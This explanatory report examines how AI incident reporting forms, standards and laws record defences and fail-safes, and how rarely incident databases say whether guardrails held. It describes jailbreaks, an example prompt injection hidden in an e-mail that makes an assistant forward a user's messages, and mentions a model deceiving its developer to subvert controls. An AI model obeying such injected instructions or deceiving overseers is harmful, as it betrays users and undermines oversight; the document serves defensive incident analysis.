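# Defences and fail-safes in AI incidents: whether they are recorded and whether they worked

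## What is the difference between a defence and a fail-safe?

AI systems can cause harm when they malfunction on their own, as when a self-driving car's software does not recognise a pedestrian, or when somebody attacks them, for instance by disguising a malicious file so that an AI malware detector passes it. The people who build and run these systems protect them with two kinds of safeguard, defensive measures and fail-safe measures. A defensive measure is in place before an incident and is meant to prevent it, such as a login, a filter on what users type, or training that hardens a model against manipulated inputs. A fail-safe measure acts once a failure or an attack is under way and moves the system into a less harmful state, for example by shutting it down, withholding its answer, undoing its last change or handing control to a person.

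Engineers in the chemical and aviation industries have long distinguished defences from fail-safes when they analyse accidents, and the distinction is just as useful for AI. Someone who knows only that a system had "safeguards" and still did damage cannot tell whether a defence failed, a fail-safe did not activate, or the operator had only one of the two.

### Incidents, near misses and attacks

An AI incident, following the OECD's definition, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If a hospital's triage software ranks a heart-attack patient as low priority and treatment comes too late, that is an incident. If a nurse notices the wrong ranking in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have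 caused harm but did not, either through luck or because a safeguard worked.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged near harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, mostly requires harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results.

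Many of the safeguards surround large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input, normally from the user, that gets the model to help anyway. For example, a chatbot refuses to write working malware, so the user rewords the request and receives the code. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that the model reads, and its victim is normally the user. For example, someone hides an instruction in an e-mail. When the recipient asks an AI assistant to summarise her inbox, the assistant follows the instruction as if it came from her and forwards her messages to a stranger.

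A guardrail is a defensive measure around a language model that checks or restricts its inputs, outputs or actions. A bank has one if it runs every customer message past a second, smaller model that looks for abuse before the chatbot receives the message. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of such mechanisms, sort them by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. They also write down exactly what an attacker must achieve. Let R be the model's response and G the harmful goal. Against a guardrail that inspects responses, a jailbreak succeeds only if

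Assess(guardrail, R) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the guardrail lets the response through and the response serves the harmful goal. An attack therefore succeeds only if the model's own training and the guardrail both fail. If the model itself refuses, an investigator learns nothing about an output guardrail, because the guardrail had no harmful answer to inspect.

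### Two fields on a reporting form

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) gives defences and fail-safes separate fields in its taxonomy, a structured scheme for reporting AI security incidents. The taxonomy has since become the basis of an industry standard. The paper defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to one of the harms on the OECD's list. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people do not gain access to information, integrity means that information stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it.

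Field I2.5 covers security measures, with the question (spelling corrected) "What security measures were used? Were they circumvented and if yes how?" The reporter lists each measure and its configuration. Bieringer and colleagues want this recorded because they see value in knowing which measures existed before an incident and did not prevent it, especially for guardrails around language models.

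The sample answer concerns adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately distorted inputs to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. In the example, the developers distorted a random tenth of the data at three strengths. The attacker then used a different kind of distortion, and according to the entry, the defence "was not circumvented".

Field I2.6 is for fail-safe measures: "Were there any fail-safe measures implemented?" The guidance gives rebooting the system and not outputting a classification as examples. In the sample answer, the system "fell back on human intervention to prevent further harm".

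Question I2.5 covers whether a measure existed and what its outcome was, but I2.6 covers only whether one existed. A reporter could truthfully answer yes to I2.6 if the system had a shutdown switch that nobody pressed. The sample answer describes a fallback that took place, which is more than the question requires. The mismatch is probably due to the word "implemented", which can mean either built or carried out. Someone who reads the completed form later may be unable to tell which the reporter meant.

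### What engineers mean by fail-safe

Merriam-Webster's *Fail-safe* dates the adjective to 1931. Dictionary.com's *fail safe* dates it to 1945–50 and derives it from the verb phrase "to fail safe(ly)". The idea is older than either date. In 1869, George Westinghouse equipped a locomotive with compressed-air brakes that needed air pressure from the locomotive to work, so a broken pipe left the train without them. In the system he patented on 5 March 1872, every car carried its own reservoir of air, and a loss of pressure in the line applied the brakes. According to the engineering society ASME, any fault in the line, even the train breaking in two, stopped the train.

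This brake is so good because the loss of pressure is both the failure and the trigger, so nobody has to notice the fault. Few fail-safe measures in AI have that property. Before an operator can roll back a change or take a chatbot offline, a monitor or a person has to detect that something is wrong, and detection is unreliable. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. In those cases, a fail-safe triggered by the monitors would have received its signal late or not at all.

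A fail-safe also needs a safe state to put the system in. *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, the US federal rules for automatic train control, defines a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage to equipment when the system fails. A stopped train is usually in such a state. Irwin Law's *Fail-safe*, a legal publisher's glossary entry, gives the example of a self-driving car that pulls over because it cannot work out another safe response. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, and some AI systems may not be able to either. If a hospital has come to rely on its triage software, switching it off during a busy night may itself cause harm.

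*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives two definitions of "fail-safe" and notes that they are opposing design choices. Under the first, a failing system protects life, property and data, even if its security suffers. Under the second, "fail-safe" is a synonym for "fail-secure", and the failing system stays secure even if something or someone suffers damage. In a fire, for example, an electric door lock that is fail-safe in the first sense releases so that people can get out, while a fail-secure lock stays shut so that nobody can get in.

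An AI company faces the same choice when the filter in front of its chatbot crashes. It can stop the chatbot from answering until the filter is back, which blocks forbidden answers but leaves legitimate users without a service, or it can let the chatbot run unfiltered. Designers could defend either arrangement as "fail-safe", depending on which loss they fear most, so Shirey advises writers of internet standards never to use the term without defining it. The broad definition given at the outset, a mechanism that moves the system to a less harmful state, covers both. It does not specify who the state is less harmful to, so an investigator has to decide that case by case.

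### The bow-tie diagram

Accident analysts use a standard diagram, the bowtie, to show how the two kinds of safeguard relate. It dates back to at least 1979, when it appeared in course notes of the chemical company ICI, and Royal Dutch Shell had made it part of its business practice by the early 1990s. The CAA's *Creating BowTies* (2020), a guide from Britain's civil aviation regulator, explains how to draw one. The analyst puts the "top event", which is undesirable but recoverable, at the centre. Sofema Online's *Introduction to Bowtie Analysis EASA & FAA*, training material built on aviation regulators' definitions, describes this event as the moment when control over the hazard is lost but no damage has yet followed. The analyst lists the threats that could lead to the top event on the left and the consequences that could follow from it on the right. Preventive barriers go on the lines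 between the threats and the top event, and recovery barriers go on the lines between the top event and the consequences.

For example, a shop might have an AI assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. The top event is that the assistant starts to act on an attacker's instructions. The threats on the left might include a prompt injection in a customer's e-mail, a jailbreak in the chat window and a stolen staff password. An input filter is meant to stop the first two, and a second login step is meant to stop the third. The consequences on the right are that the shop pays false refunds or a customer's address leaks. The barriers on this side might be a limit on refunds per hour, a rule that an employee approves every large refund, and a switch that takes the assistant offline.

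The CAA's method also includes escalation factors, which are anything that might make a barrier less effective. For the shop, an obvious candidate is the number of approval requests, because an employee who gets hundreds a day will not read each one carefully. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same difficulty about AI monitoring in general, where high volumes of alerts create a heavy load for the people who check them.

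Fail-safe measures sit to the right of the top event because they act after the failure, which can still be before any harm. The CAA describes recovery controls as ones that either prevent the consequence or reduce its severity. If the employee rejects a false refund, the attacker has steered the assistant and the assistant has failed, but the shop has lost nothing. Withholding a classification, one of the examples in field I2.6, can work the same way. If an image classifier returns no label for a scan that looks tampered with, no wrong label reaches the doctor. The sample answer in that field refers to "further harm" and describes a case in which harm had already begun and the fallback ended it.

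The definition of an AI security incident that Bieringer and colleagues use requires harm. If a defence stops an attack outright, or a fail-safe works completely, the event is a near miss and doesn't count as an incident. A collection that follows this definition strictly therefore leaves out the attacks that safeguards kept from causing any harm. It can still include safeguards that failed, safeguards that limited the damage, and defences that held on one path while the attacker got in by another.

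### Cases that do not sort themselves

Whether a safeguard is a defence or a fail-safe depends on when it acts, not on when it was installed. The shop has to set its refund limit before an attack, but the limit is a fail-safe because it restricts what an attacker can take once he is in.

Output filters are harder to classify. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, a guardrail that blocks a response replaces it with a safe one, such as a short apology, but by then the model has already produced the harmful text. The filter is therefore a fail-safe, on the right of the bow tie, if the top event is "the model writes forbidden material", and a defence, on the left, if the top event is "forbidden material reaches the user". Bieringer and colleagues leave room for both, since they want guardrails reported among the existing security measures and list a withheld output among the fail-safes. Either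 classification is correct, but analysts have to name their top event before they classify anything. Two people who compare incidents have to name the same one, or their counts will differ merely because they classified the same measures differently.

Many chatbots display an answer as the model generates it, so a filter may stop the answer when half of it is already on the screen. The filter has then acted during the harm, and whether it helped depends on what the user had already seen. Ten lines of general background are of little use to an attacker, but the first sentence may have given him the one detail he was missing.

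An account ban can act first as a fail-safe and then as a defence. When a company bans a user in the middle of an attack, the ban is a fail-safe because it cuts the attack short. Afterwards, it is a defence because it stops the same account from being used again, but a narrow defence, since the person behind the account may open another. If the company imposes the ban a week after the attack has ended, the ban does not limit the harm in that incident, and an entry that lists it as a fail-safe would be misleading.

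Human review can be either a defence or a fail-safe. An employee who must approve every action before the assistant takes it is part of the normal process and, in most analyses, a defence. An employee who takes over because an alarm has gone off is a fail-safe. Monitoring by itself is neither. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI providers' monitoring in layers, with quick classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower analysis of whatever those classifiers flag, and periodic reviews of accumulated logs. A quick classifier that can block what it screens is a safeguard, but a log review that finds an attack three days later doesn't change the system until someone acts on it.

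### The states a safeguard can be in

An investigator can't tell whether a safeguard worked just from knowing that it existed. Reliability engineers use "demand" for any occasion when a safeguard has to act, whether it succeeds or fails. The table applies the term to a filter meant to stop the shop's assistant from revealing customers' addresses.

| State | Example | Was there a demand on the filter? |
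|---|---|---|
| Absent | The shop never installed a filter. | No, there was no filter |
| Switched off | An engineer disabled the filter for maintenance, and the assistant revealed an address. | Yes, and nothing was running to meet it |
| Not relevant to this attack | The filter was running, and the attacker obtained a false refund. | No |
| Circumvented | The filter was running, and an answer with an address in it got through. | Yes, and the filter failed |
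| Partly effective | The filter cut the answer off after the street name. | Yes, and the filter met it in part |
| Held | The filter blocked the answer, and no address got out. | Yes, and the filter met it |

The sample answer in field I2.5 belongs in the third row because the developers had not prepared the model for this type of attack. A distortion of an image can be written as a list of changes δ, one for each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, and its L2 norm is the overall length, √(Σ δᵢ²). The training in the example used distortions of L∞ size 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so no pixel in them changed by more than 0.3. The attack was of the L2 type. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, an attacker who changes four pixels by the full 1.0 creates a distortion with an L2 norm of only 2, whereas a training distortion that changes all 784 pixels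 by 0.3 has an L2 norm of 8.4. The attack is much smaller by that measure, but it changes each of the four pixels by more than three times the largest change in training.

So the defence neither failed nor succeeded at its task, because the attack never tested it. Someone who counted "not circumvented" entries as successes would credit adversarial training with stopping an attack it did not affect. A form that offers only "circumvented" or "not circumvented" invites this mistake, because "not circumvented" covers both defences that held and defences that had nothing to do with the attack.

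Even the reason given in the example is incomplete, because the reporter needs the size of the distortion as well as its type. No single pixel can change by more than the L2 length of the whole distortion, so an L2 attack of length 0.3 or less stays within the range of sizes the developers trained for. If an attack that small had fooled the model, it would be fair to say the attacker circumvented the defence.

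The label is also open to a reasonable objection. The attacker may have chosen an L2 distortion because he knew that the developers had trained against the other kind. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is an adaptive attack, and in ordinary English a person who picks a route to avoid a barrier has circumvented it. The sample answer makes sense only if "circumvented" is used more narrowly, for a safeguard that was active and relevant to the attack but did not stop it. The narrower usage seems preferable because it distinguishes a measure that works badly from a gap in a set of measures, and the two need different repairs. The system's owner is no better protected in either case, though, so an assessment of the whole system should count the gap as a failure.

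Similarly, a safeguard that was switched off should count when assessing how well the operator protected the system, but not when assessing how strong that type of safeguard is, since it was not running.

"Partly effective" is the least precise of the six. It can mean that one safeguard stopped some attempts and missed others, or that it reduced the harm without preventing it. It should not cover an attack that gets through one barrier and stops at the next. *Air Accident Error Prediction*, a British document on military aviation, reproduces the psychologist James Reason's image of barriers as slices of cheese whose holes move and occasionally line up, and distinguishes a partial breach of the stack from a complete one. In a partial breach, no single safeguard has to be partly effective. The attacker circumvented one safeguard and another held, so a careful record would list them separately.

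Often nobody outside the company can fill in the table, because the news reports and public statements behind a record do not mention whether a safeguard existed or what happened to it. Such a record is source-silent, which is a gap in the evidence and not a seventh state. It is a mistake to file it under "absent", because the newspaper article could be the same whether the operator never had a filter or had one that worked on every earlier occasion.

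## What do reporting forms and laws ask about safeguards?

The company that ran an AI system may know what happened to its safeguards even when the sources behind the incident record do not mention them. Several organisations have designed forms for reporting AI incidents, and the European Union, California and New York have made some reports compulsory. To show how the safeguards performed, a report needs to cover which defences were in place, whether the attacker got around them, and what people or automatic mechanisms did once the incident began. Of the five schemes compared here, only the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues covers all of this, and no law requires anyone to use it.

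### An expert wish list

The taxonomy with fields I2.5 and I2.6 began with interviews. In mid-2024, Bieringer and colleagues held twelve calls of 30 to 60 minutes with specialists in the security industry, AI governance, market oversight and AI red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). They asked each specialist for a "wish list". To justify the small sample, they relied on a rule of thumb from usability research that about ten people are enough to bring up all the important concepts. They then compared the wishes with existing databases, the academic literature and model cards, the standard descriptions that developers publish with their models.

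Three of the twelve experts asked for a record of the security measures that existed before the incident, while half asked for a record of the attacker's intent. The other nine may still have thought defences important, because the experts were naming what came to mind, not voting on a finished list. The paper suggests a fail-safe field alongside the one for defences but doesn't give a number of experts for it, which may be why I2.6 is the less detailed question.

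The form also records some information about defences in another field, I2.4 "Access", which covers who could reach the model and its data. In the sample answer, access control limited third parties to querying the model. A reader who wants to know all the defences in an incident therefore has to read both fields.

Two authors tried the draft on 16 incidents and changed questions, sections and explanations as a result. Three authors then used the revised version to code five incidents from existing databases and mostly agreed with each other. In early 2025, several experts promised to apply the taxonomy to incidents inside their own organisations, but the paper reports no results from this. The human coders in the published tests were all authors working from existing descriptions, which is a different task from reporting on one's own system.

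Early reviewers called the taxonomy bureaucratic because it asked for facts the reporter would not know or would not want to share outside the company. A full report has 35 fields, 18 about the incident and 17 about the vulnerability behind it. The authors reply that an organisation can use a subset, and they leave open which fields should be compulsory. This makes the form easier to adopt, but I2.5 and I2.6 are among the questions a company has most reason to drop, since an honest answer may show that its defence failed.

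### The ETSI standard and the OECD's 29 criteria

In late 2025, the European standards body ETSI selected the taxonomy as the basis for a standard on exchanging AI security information. It published two parts of its specification TS 104 158 in March 2026, and neither contains the safeguard fields. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a directory of resources such as incident databases. Each record gives a resource's type, name, location and contact details, and has no fields for the incidents themselves.

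ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the form for incidents, a "common container" of 30 fields. Eight are compulsory: the format version, a title, a description, the AI system's relationship to the incident, the submitter, a link to supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

The field closest to a question about safeguards is the optional "AICIECCactionTaken", for actions taken in response to the incident. The reporter picks from "prevention", "mitigation", "ceasing" and "remediation", or writes free text. The four options don't show when the action was taken. An operator who chooses "ceasing" may have stopped the system a second after the first wrong output, which would be a fail-safe, or withdrawn the product a month later. "Prevention" is even easier to misread, because a reader could take it to mean a defence that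 was already in place, when an action taken in response to an incident can only prevent later ones.

The machine-readable schema in Annex A accepts only one of the four words, although ETSI's text allows several choices plus free text. A company whose software follows the schema strictly would have to put any explanation in the general field for additional information. The schema also describes the field for steps to reproduce the incident as "any actions taken in response to the AI incident", apparently through a copying error, so some companies may enter their responses to the incident in the wrong field.

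ETSI took the structure from the OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025, which has 29 criteria. Annex B of Part 2 reprints them. Criterion 27, "If applicable, action(s) taken", offers the same four options, but the OECD asks for details of every option the reporter selects. An OECD report can therefore contain more detail about the response than a record that follows ETSI's schema. Criterion 27 is not one of the OECD's seven mandatory criteria. Those seven and the version number are ETSI's eight compulsory fields.

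Neither form has a field for the defences that existed before the incident. The closest field is the system's maximum autonomy level, which includes the option "low-action autonomy (human-in-the-loop)". For the shop with the refund assistant, this option would show that the owner had arranged for an employee to approve refunds, but not whether the employee looked at the false refund.

The safeguard fields may still appear in Part 3, which is listed in both published parts as the "Security Container". While preparing the standard, ETSI found that AI safety and AI security call for different incident information, so a separate security form makes sense. Part 3 appeared to be unpublished in June 2026, when the committee's page at ETSI listed only Parts 1 and 2. Until it is published, a company can follow the standard fully without mentioning a defence. Bieringer and colleagues describe their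 taxonomy as the basis of an established industry standard, but that description is premature given what ETSI has published, and the reference list of Part 2 does not include their paper.

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, will probably also resemble the OECD's form. According to a presentation from NIST, the US standards institute, the drafters want it to stay compatible with the OECD's framework, and the draft has 36 data elements in five categories. The largest category describes the harm. Another, "Incident analysis", could include a failed defence.

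### CSET's components and the Agarwal schema

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the components that a compulsory US reporting system should contain. The list includes "Existing safeguards and policies" under context and circumstances and, separately, "Incident response", for measures such as mitigation and termination. It has no item for whether the existing safeguards failed. A conscientious reporter might mention a failure under "Mechanism of harm", which covers contributing factors such as system vulnerabilities.

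Dixon and Frase also want companies to report near misses, because these could reveal the conditions that prevented harm. They give the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car happens to be at the crossing, a case in which no safeguard worked. Their form puts harm averted by chance in the same category as harm that somebody or something intercepted, so a reader would need the written description to tell whether a safeguard worked. The OECD treats near misses as a type of "hazard", which is one of the severity levels on its form.

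*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and merges their fields into a schema of 30, adding new fields for severity, causes and further types of harm. Eight of the 30 fields describe harm, and none describes safeguards or the response. A failed defence could appear under "Incident cause(s)", since the paper's examples of causes in telecoms and energy include exploited weaknesses and oversight errors. The schema has no field for a defence that held or a shutdown that kept an outage short, although the data is meant to help people devise mitigation strategies.

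| Scheme | Which defences existed? | Did the attacker circumvent them? | What happened once the incident had begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues | Yes: I2.5, "Security measures" | Yes, in the same field | Yes: I2.6, "Fail safe measures" |
| ETSI, Part 1 | No | No | No |
| ETSI, Part 2 | No | No | In part: "AICIECCactionTaken" (optional) |
| OECD, 29 criteria | No | No | In part: "If applicable, action(s) taken" (optional) |
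| Dixon and Frase, for CSET | Yes: "Existing safeguards and policies" | No | Yes: "Incident response" |
| Agarwal and Nene | No | No | No |

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The latter are the most capable models of the kind used in chatbots.

Article 73, which ETSI reprints in Part 1, covers high-risk systems. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete if a complete one follows. The provider must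 then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article does not require the provider to list the defences that were in place or report what happened to them.

One clause does help to preserve evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a hasty repair might destroy evidence that a filter was circumvented. Fail-safe measures such as rollback also alter the system, but the clause restricts investigations, so an emergency rollback is probably still lawful. A careful operator would save a copy of the system and its logs first.

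The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. The draft template has five sections, according to the law firm summary OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues quote two of the Commission's questions about causes, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and explain that the definitive root cause can wait for the final report. (Their bibliography links these questions to the Commission's template for general-purpose models, but the serial numbers and EU database numbers they mention alongside fit high-risk products better.)

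A provider could truthfully answer both questions without mentioning a defence, for example by writing "The assistant followed an instruction hidden in an e-mail" for either. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) also aims to align with the OECD's framework where possible, and that framework has no field for existing defences.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties of providers of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*.

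Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but providers may choose another. It also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. These rules cover how a system is built, not what to report when it fails. The provider's technical documentation can show an authority which security measures the system was supposed to have, but not whether they were running at the time of the incident.

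A British code of practice, which ETSI largely adopted in a separate baseline standard, has stricter requirements for plans. According to ETSI's Part 1, developers and operators must create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan, and operators must log system and user actions to support investigations. An operator who complies should have much of the evidence about its safeguards, but the rule does not require that evidence to be included in an incident report.

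Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The phrase covers fixes made in response to an incident, but not the safeguards already in place when it happened. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers can sign the Code, which is voluntary, to show that they comply with the Act.

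The final text of the Code, from July 2025, comes closer than the Act to requiring providers to report whether safeguards worked. A provider that has signed it must report what it has done or plans to do in response to the incident, and analyse the root cause, including any safeguard failures or circumventions that contributed to the harmful output. The report must include a guardrail that an attacker got past, but it can leave out guardrails that held or had nothing to do with the attack. A researcher therefore can't tell a product whose only guardrail failed from one where four out of five worked.

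Bieringer and colleagues list fail-safe measures among the things providers must report under the Code, but they cite its second draft. The final text includes such measures as part of the response to an incident. As act legal notes, the Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives providers one less reason to withhold information about a failed guardrail.

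### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers of frontier models, the most capable models, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, why the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but no required item covers safeguards.

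Two of the law's four types of incident are nevertheless hard to describe without mentioning safeguards. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. Somebody must have got past the access controls or abused them. The other is a model deceiving its developer. To explain why such an event qualifies, the developer has to reveal that the model acted against a control, but doesn't have to say which other controls existed or whether one of them stopped it.

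New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. Information about controls will therefore enter New York's reports in the same indirect way. Developers have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, which leaves less time to find out what a safeguard did.

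### What a corrective action leaves unknown

Suppose the shop reports that its assistant revealed a customer's address and that the shop has now installed a better filter. The entry could be the same whether the shop had no filter before, an engineer had switched the filter off, the attacker had circumvented it, or it had cut the answer off only after the street name.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exact. Let S be the state of the old filter and A the corrective action in the report. Then

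P(S | A) = P(A | S) × P(S) / P(A).

If the shop would have taken the same action whatever the old filter did, P(A | S) equals P(A) for every state and the formula reduces to P(S | A) = P(S), so the reader learns nothing about the old filter from the report.

Some corrective actions are more informative, such as "switched the filter back on", which fits only one of the four histories. A repair sometimes identifies the weak point, but a company may also choose the repair that is quickest or most visible. If an attacker gets around the shop's filter, the shop may leave the filter alone and have an employee approve every answer. A form that allows only the entry "mitigation" doesn't capture even these hints.

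If companies only have to report incidents that cause harm, their reports can't show how often a defence works, even if the form asks a good question about circumvention. Suppose attackers try 100 prompt injections on one shop's assistant and three succeed, while another shop faces three attempts and all succeed. If each success causes reportable harm, the authority receives three reports of a failed defence from each shop and none of the 97 attempts that the first shop blocked.

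### Short forms and detailed forms

There is a reasonable case for short forms. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a wider reporting duty may add to the burden on companies and authorities, particularly if officials review reports by hand. Dixon and Frase chose their components partly for ease of use, because they expect a pragmatic scheme to encourage more reporting than a sophisticated one. They suggest an even shorter version for the public that focuses on the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

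Reporters also often lack the facts at first. A provider that has two days to report a failure in the power grid may not yet know which component failed or how. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that facts such as the number of users harmed may be better left to a follow-up report. The reporter also may not be the company that built the guardrail. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system must inform the provider about a serious incident, and must report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider. The business may never have seen a list of the provider's defences.

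Sidhu and colleagues argue that if forms recorded details such as missing safeguards, analysts could use many reports together to check whether models without a particular safeguard are involved in harm disproportionately often. They also warn that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

How long a form should be therefore depends partly on who investigates afterwards. A title, a description and a contact address may be enough if an authority sends its own investigators, but if nobody investigates, the report may be the only evidence. CSET recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that are not apparent at the time of reporting. Article 73 instead requires the provider to investigate, in cooperation with the authorities, and the provider has the most to lose from finding that its own defence failed.

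The argument from unknown facts is weaker for safeguards, because a provider should know on the first day that it had a filter and whether it shut the system down, even if it may need weeks to find out how an attacker got past the filter. The first report could list the defences and emergency measures, and the complete report that Article 73 already expects could explain how they performed. This would add little work, since I2.5 and I2.6 are two of 35 fields.

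Secrecy is a harder problem, because the list of defences in field I2.5 would help the next attacker if it leaked. A shorter form without the list would avoid that risk, but it would leave the authority knowing no more about the defences than the attacker does.

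## How often do incident records say whether a safeguard worked?

Most public records of AI incidents leave out whether a safeguard worked. The clearest count comes from the Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents (systems that act through tools, such as by running commands or sending e-mails). The registry has a field for the outcome of the safeguards, but for 390 of its 487 records (80%), the sources do not include that information.

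### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The team collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, press reports and court records, and then merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs at least one source that the team retrieved and a sentence quoted word for word from it. The team set aside another 52 leads because it could not retrieve a source for them.

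Three parts of each record concern safeguards: a description of the guardrail, its "bypass status" (whether the attack or the agent got past it) and the remediation (the repair made afterwards). The curators list a guardrail only if the source explicitly supports it. If the source doesn't mention one, they enter "unknown" rather than assume the operator had none.

Kumar and colleagues exclude safeguard outcomes from their statistics because the sources cover them so poorly, and the size of the gap justifies that decision. For another uncertain label, the agent's role in an event, they calculated how much their results would change if all 113 debatable records were labelled one way or the other. The share of agent-caused cases with real harm ranged from 27% to 42%, which is still informative. The same calculation is useless for safeguards, because the share circumvented in the whole catalogue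 could lie anywhere in a range 80 percentage points wide, whatever the 97 records with a known outcome contain.

Enkrypt AI is more optimistic on its public website, the *Agent Incident Registry*, where it tells security teams that they can look up which guardrail was present and whether it held, and that every record is coded for both. The claim about coding is correct only if "unknown" counts as a code. A team that consults the registry can expect an answer in about one case in five. An outcome may also be neither "bypassed" nor "held", as in a case on the front page where a safety layer blocked the wrong thing.

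One curator assigned or settled the registry's initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This catches slips but can't show whether two people would have chosen the same label independently, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure.

The records also depend heavily on a few publishers. The paper's main analysis covers 336 records of generative systems that acted themselves, and 75 of those records come from a single independent research site. Removing that site raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest sites eliminates half the records and raises the share to 40%. If one prolific researcher started or stopped mentioning guardrails, the catalogue would change noticeably even if the guardrails stayed the same.

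Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collect and how they label them. A company that sells guardrails might benefit from a catalogue with many agents that lack them. However, Kumar and colleagues publish no figure on how guardrails performed, the statistic that would be most useful for advertising.

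### The AI Incident Database and its taxonomies

Larger collections record even less about safeguards. Kumar and colleagues compared their collection with the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. None of the four consistently required the set of facts that Kumar and colleagues wanted about an agent's failure, including the guardrail's outcome.

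The AI Incident Database had more than 1,500 entries in July 2026, according to Bieringer and colleagues. Its editors rely mainly on public material such as news reports and legal allegations, and other researchers can add their own classifications. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most prominent classifications. CSET's harm taxonomy, which then covered 214 incidents, classifies the kind of harm and separates harm from near misses. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which covered 188, classifies what the AI system was for, how its developers built it and which technical faults led to the harm.

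Neither was designed to track safeguards. An annotator could record a weak defence as a technical fault, but a list of faults has no obvious place for a defence that held. Guardrails are partly meant to stop misuse, but Paeth and colleagues say the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy fits poorly when somebody misuses a system that works as intended, for example to make a deepfake.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a way to fill gaps in incident records by inferring technical causes, which outsiders seldom know. If a translation program produces an offensive sentence, the annotator looks up earlier incidents with translation programs, consults experts, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". The method is sensible for technical causes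 because systems built in similar ways tend to fail in similar ways. It would work less well for safeguards, because other companies' incidents are little help in guessing whether an engineer at one company had switched off a filter on a particular day.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a safeguard worked. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to the person writing the record from information that is unattainable for everyone, for example because the system's logs were incomplete or someone destroyed them. Compulsory reporting would help only with the first kind.

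Logs are especially important for agents because they can show that an agent tried a command and a control blocked it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out that the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AVID contain no activity logs, system details or information about the agent's tools.

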